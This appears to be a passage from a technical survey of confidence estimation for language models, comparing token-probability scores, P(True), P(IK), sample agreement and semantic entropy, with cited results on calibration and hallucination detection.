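The second answer could be the name of the wrong person, where the first token was a guess. Shorinwa and colleagues warn that token probabilities mislead in such cases, because the later tokens are probable only given the earlier mistake. The third answer could be a sentence in which only the final date is in doubt. It ranks highest by first-token probability and by geometric mean, but lowest by product and by minimum.

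*Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) and *Functional Entropy* (2026) both use the minimum token probability as a confidence score. *Functional Entropy* explains that a single improbable token may indicate an unreliable answer. But the token may also just be an unusual word. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) makes this objection to length-normalised scores, and it applies even more to the minimum. If nine tokens have a probability of .99 and one rare synonym has .01, the geometric mean is .63 and the minimum is .01. Some methods therefore weight tokens by their importance to the meaning. TokenSAR, for example, removes each token in turn and gives more weight to those whose removal changes the meaning most.

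Removing the effect of length can also remove useful information. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, averaged over tokens because harder programming questions need longer answers, and they did not want length to influence the comparison. *TokUR* (2025) tested length normalisation on reasoning tasks and found that it consistently lowered the AUROC of the answer's log-probability. A score that simply ranked shorter answers higher was competitive on every dataset. A summed score may therefore separate correct from incorrect answers partly because the model writes more on difficult problems.

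None of these scores is guaranteed to be calibrated. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) finds that length-normalised scores are still poorly calibrated to output quality. Rescaling the scores doesn't solve this. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) limits extreme log-probabilities and maps the rest onto a scale from 0 to 1, so the most probable answer in the test set scores 1 whatever its actual probability. The rescaled score looks like a probability, but it depends on which other answers are in the set.

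### Several wordings of one answer

A model divides its probability among all the ways to word an answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a multiple-choice question that asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is a good answer but not one of the options. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", the only sensible option, so "puddle" can score higher.

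Small changes in wording also affect an answer's probability. When Holtzman and colleagues scored reasons for a bar to close, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. If these are natural logarithms, the second is about 55 times less probable, though it is almost the same explanation.

They proposed dividing the probability of each option by its probability in a similar context without the question:

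$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

For "The bar closed because", the shorter context is "because". The ratio measures how much the question raises the probability of the option, so an option is no longer ranked low merely because its wording is rare. With the largest GPT-3 model, choosing the option with the highest ratio instead of the most probable option raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. The ratio can exceed 1, so it can rank options but cannot serve as a confidence without adjustment.

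Holtzman and colleagues also tested whether competition between wordings was why raw probability did poorly. They reversed questions about cause and effect, so that each option became the context and the model always scored the same sentence. This removed the competition between wordings. Choosing by raw probability became more accurate for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and became slightly less accurate for three, including the largest. They conclude that competition was the main cause, but these mixed results support that only weakly.

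*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows when competition cannot change which option is chosen. It measures competition as the probability of all wordings of each option, minus the probability of the listed wording, added over the options. If the options in the Australian example are "Canberra" and "Sydney", the total is 0.25. Competition cannot change the choice if the strings outside the list have less total probability than the gap between the top two options. Suppose two options have 0.60 and 0.20, and other strings share the remaining 0.20. Even if all of those strings were wordings of the second option, its total would be only 0.40, so the first option would still be chosen. Competition can still affect the confidence, since the first option's true total could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.80.

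### Multiple choice

Multiple choice with lettered options avoids both problems, because each answer is a single token with few alternative spellings. The prompt labels the options (A), (B), (C) and so on, and the tester reads the probability of each letter. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) reads ratings from 1 to 5 in a similar way. It still has to keep the formatting consistent and match the leading space, since a model can treat a word with a space before it as a different token.

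Kadavath and colleagues gave the best-known early evidence that letter probabilities can be calibrated. They tested four of Anthropic's base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and several other question sets. The largest models' probabilities closely matched their accuracy, even on TruthfulQA. Calibration was usually better in larger models, and it improved when the prompt contained five solved examples. It was worse when the model had to write out the chosen option instead of its letter. Training a model to predict text rewards accurate token probabilities, which may partly explain these results. But Kim and Kang later found that the token scores of fixed answers shifted greatly when the preceding prompt changed, so good calibration in one format need not carry over to another.

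A letter's probability also measures only how an option compares with the others on the list, so the letter probabilities can add up to nearly 1 even if every option is wrong. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", which requires the model to judge whether any of the others is correct. This change made both accuracy and calibration much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and twenty solved examples did not help.

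An option's letter and position can also affect its score. A model may give "A" a high probability whatever answer it stands for, or favour the option listed last. Holtzman and colleagues describe an earlier correction for GPT-3 that targeted biases towards the most frequent label in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt and common tokens. The correction used the model's outputs on inputs with no content to measure these biases.

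Another check is to change the order of the options. Suppose the options are Canberra and Sydney, and a model gives Canberra a probability of .7 as option A and .3 as option B. The letter then accounts for the entire preference, and averaging over the two orders gives .5. If Canberra instead gets .8 and .6, the average is .7, and the model favours Canberra as well as the letter A. Averaging removes the letter's contribution in these examples, but it doesn't show that the .7 is calibrated.

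### Temperature and access to the probabilities

Temperature changes token probabilities as well as samples. If two options have probabilities of .95 and .05, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the first to about .76, while a temperature of .5 raises it above .99. The first option remains the more probable one in both cases. Testers therefore need to record whether their token probabilities were calculated before or after temperature was applied.

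Kadavath and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The probabilities it gave to answer letters were badly miscalibrated at temperature 1, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three question sets. The researchers warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot correct.

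Users need token probabilities to compute token scores, but Shorinwa and colleagues noted in 2025 that many closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, do not give complete access to these probabilities. If an interface returns only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, users can compute their product, geometric mean or minimum, but can't compare the answer with ones the model didn't write. If it also returns the few most probable tokens at each position, users can compare the letters of multiple-choice options, but can add up the probabilities of only some wordings of a longer answer.

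### Answers after a chain of thought

Many models write a chain of thought first, and the tokens of the final answer then depend on it. If *r* is a reasoning text, the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x* is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\,p(y \mid x,r)$$

When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its answer's tokens depends on the reasoning it has just written. Suppose a model's reasoning about a sum leads to 12 in 60% of its attempts and to 15 in the other 40%, and it then writes the matching answer with a probability of .99. Its overall probability of answering 15 is about .40, but a tester who reads the answer token's probability after reasoning that leads to 15 records .99. Nobody can add up the answer's probability over every possible reasoning text, but repeated samples can estimate the total.

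*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) demonstrated the effect with models that answer questions about images. A model reasoned and answered repeatedly, with all its earlier text still in its context. The first answer's log-probability was clearly below zero, but after one round it rose to almost zero, which is a probability near 1. On one set of questions, the more often the reasoning mentioned the predicted answer, the higher that answer's probability tended to be, even when it was wrong. Reasoning that clearly leads to an answer can have the same effect without stating it word for word.

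*Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that reasoning before answering raised models' confidence in both correct and incorrect answers, but more so in the incorrect ones. Calibration worsened for most of the models. Similarly, Althoubi found that a higher answer probability was associated with errors when reasoning was switched on.

Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer does not necessarily help. In *ThinkRouter* (2026), reasoning that led to a wrong answer mostly had fewer steps with a low top-token probability than reasoning that led to a right one. The experiment passed mixtures of possible tokens between steps, so the pattern may differ for ordinary written reasoning. Scoring only the important tokens brings back the problem of length. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a product over selected tokens depends on both their number and their probabilities, so it is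 unclear which of the two is informative.

### P(True)

P(True) replaces the probability of writing an answer with the probability of judging it correct. Kadavath and colleagues computed it as follows:

1. They gave the model a question and sampled an answer at temperature 1.
2. They wrote a new prompt with the question, the proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False".
3. They read the probability that the model's next reply would be the option for True.

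This largely avoids the problems of length and wording, because the model chooses between the same two options whatever the answer's length or wording. But it can also bring back the problem of the model preferring one option letter. True is option A in all of the paper's printed prompts, so any preference for A would raise P(True) for every answer. This would affect calibration more than ranking.

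Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, asks for the word True or False instead. He adds up the probabilities of common spellings of each word and computes

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_T}{p_T+p_F}$$

where $p_T$ and $p_F$ are the two totals. Dividing by their sum ignores everything else the model might have written. If the spellings of True have a total of .06 and those of False .02, P(True) is .75, although the model gives 92% of its probability to other replies.

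Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on trivia, arithmetic, word problems, programming and LAMBADA, a task in which the model supplies a missing word in a passage. With a fixed prompt containing six solved examples, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(True) separated right from wrong answers noticeably but was poorly calibrated. For example, the model gave almost all its arithmetic answers a P(True) above .5. Using twenty solved examples from the task itself improved calibration more than it improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Answers with a P(True) above .5 were correct much more often than answers in general.

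Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them improved the results on short answers, and less so on long answers such as programs. P(True) then also reflects how much the samples agree. A model was also worse at judging its own answers than those of a smaller model, perhaps because it rates its own mistakes as plausible.

### P(IK), a trained forecast

P(IK) estimates whether the model will answer correctly before it has proposed an answer. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the model and trained it, along with the rest of the model, on the results of 30 sampled answers per question. If 20 were correct and 10 were wrong, the question appeared 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". The training loss for a forecast *p* is then

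$$-20\log p - 10\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at *p* = 2/3, the model's success rate on the question.

This success rate does not always reflect knowledge. For example, if a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100, random guessing would succeed about three quarters of the time (a footnote credits this example to Owain Evans).

They first trained the 52-billion-parameter model only on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and then on every task except GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The AUROC and Brier scores treat a question as known if more than half of the sampled answers were correct:

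| Test questions | Trained on trivia only: AUROC / Brier | Trained on all but GSM8K: AUROC / Brier |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | .864 / .151 | .873 / .145 |
| Arithmetic | .928 / .194 | .987 / .042 |
| LAMBADA | .606 / .431 | .853 / .108 |
| Python functions | .687 / .164 | .881 / .109 |
| GSM8K | .624 / .200 | .752 / .121 |

The forecasts were still informative on new tasks, but they were often poorly calibrated. On LAMBADA, the model trained on trivia gave low forecasts for everything, and its Brier score was .431, much worse than the .25 from always forecasting .5. Training on the other tasks also improved the result on GSM8K, which neither version was trained on.

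P(IK) also changed with the information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When the prompt included an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, it rose to 78%, though its training had not included such articles.

P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's P(IK) averaged .463 on the questions only it got right and .408 on those only the other got right. For the second model, the averages were .477 and .409. Each model's P(IK) therefore contained some information about that model in particular, but the difference was small.

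### P(True) against answer likelihood in 2026

P(True) needs a second run of the model, so it is worth using only if it improves on scores the first run already provides. Phalod tested this in May 2026 on five small open models, using ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

He scored the full text of each option, not its letter, so length and wording still mattered. One score added the log-probabilities of the option's tokens and the other averaged them. In both cases he rescaled the results so that the options' confidences added up to 1. He then computed P(True) for the option that the averaged score had chosen. The table gives the results for his default prompt, in the order average / sum / P(True):

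| Questions and model | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC: Phi-2 | .534 | .547 / .693 / .759 | .269 / .228 / .204 | .134 / .131 / .064 |
| ARC: Qwen-1.5B | .492 | .557 / .693 / .765 | .272 / .268 / .287 | .119 / .216 / .272 |
| ARC: Qwen-7B | .602 | .555 / .753 / .886 | .268 / .204 / .238 | .166 / .155 / .239 |
| ARC: TinyLlama-1.1B | .279 | .484 / .537 / .525 | .221 / .334 / .492 | .080 / .336 / .538 |
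| ARC: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | .278 | .511 / .533 / .463 | .427 / .582 / .370 | .383 / .576 / .339 |
| TruthfulQA: Phi-2 | .468 | .590 / .659 / .608 | .255 / .289 / .242 | .109 / .237 / .073 |
| TruthfulQA: Qwen-1.5B | .439 | .611 / .634 / .548 | .244 / .356 / .355 | .075 / .351 / .307 |
| TruthfulQA: Qwen-7B | .529 | .593 / .742 / .667 | .260 / .271 / .363 | .123 / .252 / .351 |
| TruthfulQA: TinyLlama-1.1B | .265 | .562 / .503 / .363 | .194 / .344 / .552 | .040 / .392 / .591 |
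| TruthfulQA: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | .401 | .614 / .578 / .494 | .419 / .550 / .392 | .399 / .556 / .340 |

On the science questions, P(True) ranked answers better than either likelihood score for Phi-2 and both Qwen models. On TruthfulQA, the summed score had a higher AUROC than P(True) for all five models, and TinyLlama's P(True) was usually higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Phalod suggests that a model may detect weak reasoning but miss a false statement that is fluently written, though he stresses that the two question sets differ in too many ways to establish this.

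A score could rank answers well and still give poor probabilities. For Qwen-7B on the science questions, P(True) had an AUROC of .886 but a Brier score of .238. Always forecasting the model's overall accuracy of .602 would have scored .240, so miscalibration cancelled nearly all the benefit of the ranking. Phi-2 and DeepSeek were the only models for which P(True) had a better Brier score and ECE than both likelihood scores on both question sets. DeepSeek's ECE was still above .33, and its ranking was no better than chance.

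The averaged score was easy to beat on the science questions, partly because averaging makes the options look more alike. After rescaling, each option's confidence is its geometric mean divided by the sum of all the geometric means. Suppose four three-token options have geometric means of .8, .5, .4 and .3. The best option gets a confidence of only .40, while the summed score gives it .70.

The comparison with the summed score is slightly uneven, because Phalod evaluated that score on the answers it selected, while P(True) judged the answers selected by the averaged score. Part of any difference may therefore come from the answers rather than the confidence signals. The results for DeepSeek and TinyLlama on the science questions also provide little evidence about verification, because their accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. DeepSeek's model was trained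 to reason before answering, which the test did not allow.

The best score for selecting reliable answers depends on the questions. If at most 10% of the kept answers can be wrong, a user could keep 46% of Qwen-7B's answers to the science questions with P(True), 33% with the summed score and 1% with the averaged score. On TruthfulQA, even with a limit of 20%, the user could keep only 1% with P(True), compared with 35% with the summed score, which doesn't require a second run of the model.

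## What does agreement among repeated samples measure?

Agreement among repeated samples estimates the probability that the model gives a particular answer. A tester gives the model the same prompt *K* times, groups the replies by answer and takes the share of the largest group. In the invented example about Australia, this share was .80, and the model's actual probability of answering Canberra was .75. Unlike token scores, the share depends little on the exact wording of an answer or on the reasoning the model happened to write before it, and calculating it doesn't require access to token probabilities. Agreement doesn't measure accuracy directly, and how closely the two match depends partly on how developers trained the model.

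Agreement applies only to the most common answer. If a system shows the user a single reply and that reply is Sydney, the confidence in it is the share of samples that answered Sydney, which is .20.

### Sampling error and shared error

The standard error of an answer class's share has the same formula as that of accuracy in a bin, with the number of samples, *K*, replacing the number of answers. For a true share of .75, it is .137 with ten samples and .061 with fifty. Small samples also inflate agreement, because the procedure picks the largest class after drawing the samples. A model split evenly between two answers would show average agreement of .62 with ten samples and .56 with fifty.

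Taking more samples gives a closer estimate of the model's distribution over answers, but a wrong answer may have the highest probability in that distribution. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers Sydney with probability .75 and Canberra with probability .25. Canberra, the correct answer, would be the majority answer in about 2% of sets of ten samples and almost never in sets of fifty. The samples are independent draws, but they come from one model and one prompt, so a misconception or a misread question can affect all of them.

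Taking a majority vote among repeated samples can make results worse. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Bahuguna that used GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for one small model and on 65.7% for another.

### Origin in majority voting

Researchers first used agreement to get better answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains of thought per question and kept the most common final answer. In one example, the model had to find the distance between a cyclist's two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding gave 40 because the model subtracted only the first distance. Two sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25. One subtracted both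 distances from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

The method, called self-consistency, relies on correct lines of reasoning reaching the same answer while mistaken ones reach many different answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. Five or ten samples gave most of the benefit. The method needs final answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or option letters.

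Wang and colleagues also found that agreement on GSM8K was highly correlated with accuracy and suggested that low agreement could show when a model is unsure. Other researchers have since used agreement to decide when a system should decline to answer, stop sampling or pass a question to a more expensive model.

Weighting votes by the model's probability or confidence has brought little benefit. When Wang and colleagues weighted PaLM's votes by length-normalised probability, accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, compared with 74.4% for an unweighted vote. The scores were close because the probabilities were similar. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight open models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than an unweighted vote, and weighting left the chosen answer unchanged 98.5% of the time.

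### Semantic entropy

Agreement ignores how the replies outside the largest class are distributed. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed a measure that uses all the classes. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the model's distribution over answer classes *c*:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x)$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more classes. In the Australian example, the entropy over the four strings is

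$$-(.50\ln .50 + .15\ln .15 + .10\ln .10 + .25\ln .25) \approx 1.21$$

in units called nats. After grouping the three wordings of Canberra, it is

$$-(.75\ln .75 + .25\ln .25) \approx .56$$

More than half of the entropy over strings therefore came from uncertainty about wording. A tester without access to token probabilities can estimate the entropy over answers from the share of samples that give each answer. Eight replies of Canberra and two of Sydney give an estimate of 0.50 nats.

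Two questions can have the same agreement but different entropies. If half the replies give one answer and the other half all give a second answer, the entropy is 0.69. If the other half are split evenly among five other answers, it is 1.50. Entropy can rank answers, but it isn't on a probability scale, so it has to be converted to a probability before anyone can check its calibration.

Kuhn and colleagues put two replies in the same class if each entails the other when read as an answer to the question. "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" pass this test when the question asks for the capital of France. A small language model trained to recognise entailment made the comparisons.

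They tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of open models from 2022. In ten samples per TriviaQA question, the largest model gave an average of 1.89 distinct answers when it got the question right and 3.89 when it got it wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of .83, slightly above the .79 from counting the distinct answers. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage, semantic entropy had an AUROC of .77 and counting had .66.

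### What semantic entropy can and cannot detect

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ran a much wider test in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. They tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, search queries and arithmetic. For each of the 30 combinations of model and question set, they took ten samples per question and scored a separate answer generated at low temperature. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of .790, compared with .698 for P(True), .691 for entropy over strings and .687 for a predictor trained on the model's internal states.

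The method targets arbitrary errors, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly named the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly named G12D. The researchers did not expect the method to catch errors that a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions from its training data.

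Semantic entropy beat methods that can also detect consistent errors, so the researchers inferred that arbitrary errors were a large part of these models' mistakes. The choice of task probably contributed to that share. Several of the question sets come with passages that contain the answers, and the researchers withheld them to make the questions harder and induce more arbitrary errors.

Later results fit this division between arbitrary and consistent errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied semantic entropy to TruthfulQA, the set of questions about popular misconceptions, with five samples per question. Wrong answers averaged slightly higher entropy than right ones (.115 against .060), but the AUROC was only .58.

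Tan and colleagues separated errors that varied between samples from errors that a model repeated in every sample. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of .82 to .92 when the wrong answers varied and .36 to .54 when they were unanimous. The low figures follow almost directly from selecting unanimous errors, because answers that all fall into a single class have the minimum possible entropy, and no correct answer can have lower entropy than that.

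Entropy over samples still works well on average when answers are easy to compare. Althoubi grouped eight answers per question by exact matching, and the average AUROC of entropy over five benchmarks was between .83 and .88 for every model tested.

### Ding's audit of agreement

Ding asked how far agreement can be trusted as a confidence score on hard questions. He analysed 265,000 samples that 53 students collected for a graduate course. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000. Each student used the GPT-4.1 family, released in 2025, to compare either two models or two prompts, and drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1. The table gives the mean agreement, how often the most common answer was right, and the rank correlation between agreement and that answer's correctness.

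| Comparison | GPQA: agreement / accuracy / correlation | AIME: agreement / accuracy / correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Size: GPT-4.1 nano | .76 / .40 / .21 | .39 / .23 / .47 |
| Size: GPT-4.1 mini | .83 / .51 / .30 | .51 / .32 / .59 |
| Prompt: mini, direct answer | .80 / .52 / .26 | .58 / .36 / .55 |
| Prompt: mini, chain of thought | .79 / .58 / .38 | .61 / .44 / .58 |
| Top model: GPT-4.1 mini | .82 / .52 / .35 | .46 / .24 / .52 |
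| Top model: GPT-4.1 | .89 / .48 / .20 | .46 / .17 / .31 |

The twelve correlations range from .20 to .59. Ding calls them weak, but correctness takes only two values, which limits how high they can go. If half the answers are right and no agreement scores are tied, even a perfect ranking has a correlation of .87. Without ties, the lowest correlation would correspond to an AUROC of about .6 and the highest to about .86. Agreement was therefore a fairly good guide for GPT-4.1 mini on competition mathematics and a poor one for GPT-4.1 on the science questions.

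GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of its GPQA entries, and its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those (95% interval 40% to 56%). By subtraction, it was wrong in about two thirds of the entries with lower agreement, so its answers were more often correct when agreement was high. For GPT-4.1 mini with chain of thought, 28% of the high-agreement answers were wrong.

Many of the confident errors recurred. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who tested GPT-4.1 found at least 80% agreement among the samples, with no more than 30% of them correct. On average, only two or three students sampled each question under the same condition, which weakens the evidence that the errors recur. Ding also found a few questions that seemed ambiguous or had the wrong answer listed as correct, which would make the model look confidently wrong when it was right.

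He also compared agreement with other signals on 50 GPQA questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. The rank correlation with correctness was .31 for agreement, .21 for stated confidence and .19 for P(True). However, stated confidence had a lower (better) area under the risk-coverage curve than agreement, .30 against .44. Only 39 of the questions had a usable stated confidence. All the differences were small relative to the uncertainty in a sample of this size. On AIME, the program could read a stated confidence for only three of 50 questions.

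An exploratory check on three Claude models found a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest agreement, .94 on average, yet 36% of its answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong, compared with 20% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ding points out that Opus was also less accurate overall (.58, against .63 for Sonnet), but on 48 questions the difference is only two answers. He took only ten samples per question and could not control the temperature or switch off the models' internal reasoning.

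The main audit is also limited because the students may have shared code and Ding chose which comparisons to emphasise after earlier analyses of the data. In his repeat with a logged model version, GPT-4.1 again showed higher agreement than mini without higher accuracy, but the difference in correlation could have been due to chance. The evidence that GPT-4.1's agreement is too high is therefore stronger than the evidence that its agreement ranks answers worse than mini's.

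Agreement was useful for deciding how many samples to take. A rule that stopped sampling once the answers converged used 19.8 samples on average instead of 50, with the same error rate. Agreement was less useful for choosing which model should answer a question. Sending low-agreement questions to a larger model gave an accuracy of at most .36, while using mini for every question gave .40.

### Agreement when the model must choose from a list

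On a multiple-choice question with four options, at least a quarter of the samples must give the most common answer, so agreement can't fall below .25. A model that guessed at random would average .42 agreement in ten samples and about .32 in fifty, though it would be right only 25% of the time. Each AIME question has a thousand possible answers, so random guesses would rarely match.

Lucky guesses also limit how well any signal can rank multiple-choice answers. Althoubi models this by assuming that a model knows the answer to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses evenly among the options on the rest. If *a* is its accuracy and *g* the chance of a lucky guess, then

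$$k = \frac{a-g}{1-g}, \qquad \text{highest possible AUROC} = \frac{k}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-k)\,g}{a}$$

Suppose a model either knows the answer to a question or guesses at random among the four options. Agreement among samples can then rank every known answer above every wrong one, but it doesn't separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so a lucky guess ranks above a wrong answer only half the time. Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, was right on 38.6% of the GPQA questions. Under this assumption, it knew 18% of the answers, and more than half of its correct answers were luck. The highest possible AUROC is then .735 rather than 1, so the measured .605 is better than it first appears. This limit is approximate because real models can often rule out some options without knowing the answer.

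Samples can also agree because the model prefers a letter or a position. A model that always chose A would have an agreement of 1 if the options stayed in the same order, but close to .25 if they were shuffled before every sample. Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions by shuffling the options twice. GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content in every order for 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's did for 56%. Both models chose D only about 15% of the time, whatever answer it stood for.

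Shuffling also reduced mini's accuracy from .50 to .29, which Ding takes as further evidence of a position effect. But the correct answers were already spread evenly over the four letters, so a fixed preference for some letters would not explain the drop. The confidence intervals overlap, so chance may explain some of it.

Preferences for certain answer letters differ greatly between models. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested 24 models for error patterns that overall skill could not explain. The largest was a letter preference, but most of it came from one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Within a single model, patterns across questions appeared only when a whole run shared one random seed or one set of solved examples, so testers should vary the seed between questions as well as between samples.

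Sampled answers to multiple-choice questions are easy to group, because their letters can be compared directly. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) instead used an entailment model to group answers on two four-option question sets, and the resulting semantic entropy was close to chance at predicting correctness.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

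Ding's main audit did not cover models trained to reason. Althoubi studied two of them, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights. He drew eight samples per question and calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same question would be identical. This probability was higher with reasoning on for both models on each of five benchmarks. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from .30 to .49 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from .61 to .74 on GPQA.

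A model gets fewer questions wrong when it reasons, and the questions it still gets wrong might be ones that lead to more closely matching errors. Althoubi therefore repeated the ten comparisons using only questions that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. One comparison had too few such questions, and the other nine showed the same effect.

If wrong answers match each other more often, agreement should separate right answers from wrong ones less well. On MATH-500, the AUROC of agreement for the smaller model was .918 with reasoning and .952 without, and on the other four benchmarks it averaged .805 with reasoning and .869 without. But the differences were not consistent across benchmarks, and they disappeared when Althoubi compared all the reasoning models with all the others. Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples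 were correct, from 37% to 14%. A user of a reasoning model will therefore see fewer wrong majorities, but can rely less on disagreement to reveal them.

### Grouping errors, temperature and long answers

Agreement and semantic entropy are reliable only if the program groups answers correctly. If it treats "Canberra" and "Canberra, ACT" as different answers, agreement is too low and entropy too high. If it merges KRAS G12C with G12D, a guess looks certain. Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model against manual labels and found it correct 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Ten samples form 45 pairs, so at the lower rate a program that compared every pair would make about three mistakes per question. The actual program makes fewer comparisons because it checks each reply against only one member of each existing group, but a single mistake can then put a reply in the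 wrong group or create a false one.

Some cases have no single right grouping. Farquhar and colleagues cite a question about when a British broadcaster launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program separated them and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. The grouping should follow the same standard as the correctness rule, so the two replies belong together if the year alone would count as correct.

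Temperature affects how often samples agree, and studies choose different settings. Suppose a model chooses between two single-token answers with probabilities of .75 and .25 at temperature 1. Fifteen samples would all give the first answer about 1% of the time. At temperature .5, which Tan and colleagues used, the first answer has a probability of .90, and all fifteen samples would give it about 21% of the time. Kuhn and colleagues found that .5 gave the best AUROC for semantic entropy, because higher temperatures made the answers less accurate and lower ones made them less varied. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1 and found that the sampling details made little difference.

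In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a very small model answered D with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. A mismatch in settings may explain the difference. If D's probability was close to 1, three of five samples would hardly ever give another answer, so the samples must have come from other settings or followed different text. The paper instead concludes that the model was sure of the token but unsure of the answer.

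Agreement can be low because a question has several right answers. If a user asks for any Australian state capital, a model might answer Sydney, Melbourne and Brisbane a third of the time each, giving an agreement of .33 even though every answer is right. Shorinwa and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that comes from the question itself, such as tomorrow's temperature, from uncertainty due to missing knowledge, such as the seventh decimal place of the square root of 2. Both produce the same spread of samples, so agreement works best on questions with only one right answer.

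Long answers have to be split into separate claims before they can be checked this way, because two biographies of the same person will rarely make the same claims. Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 for biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed the entropy of these answers together with the original claim. The average entropy across a claim's questions separated true from false claims better than P(True) did, although P(True) did slightly better once a user discarded more than 20% of the claims. The test was small, and claims from the same biography may share errors.

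### Agreement between different models

Samples from one model share its misconceptions, so asking a different model helps only if the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, where random errors would match a third of the time. When two models were both wrong, they usually chose the same answer more often than that. Two Llama models, one built from the other, agreed on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. Agreement on errors was higher between models that shared a developer or had similar designs, and between more accurate models.

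Ding found the same pattern in models from different developers. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of the 46 GPQA questions they had in common, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Chance would have produced about five matches, given how often each model chose each letter. Some of the matches may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two models that both gave the correct answer would then be counted as making the same error.

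Other studies found much less overlap between models' errors. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) reports that models writing programs seldom share their repeated mistakes, so combining samples from several models reveals uncertainty that samples from one model don't show. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) ran four coding agents on 50 tasks. At least three agents repeated a wrong fix on seven of the tasks, while only one did so on many others.

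These results are compatible because they count different things. The overlap Tan and colleagues report is low partly because the second model may get the question right. The multiple-choice studies consider only questions that both models got wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines the two approaches by leaving out pairs of answers that are both right, then calculating how often the remaining pairs are wrong in the same way.

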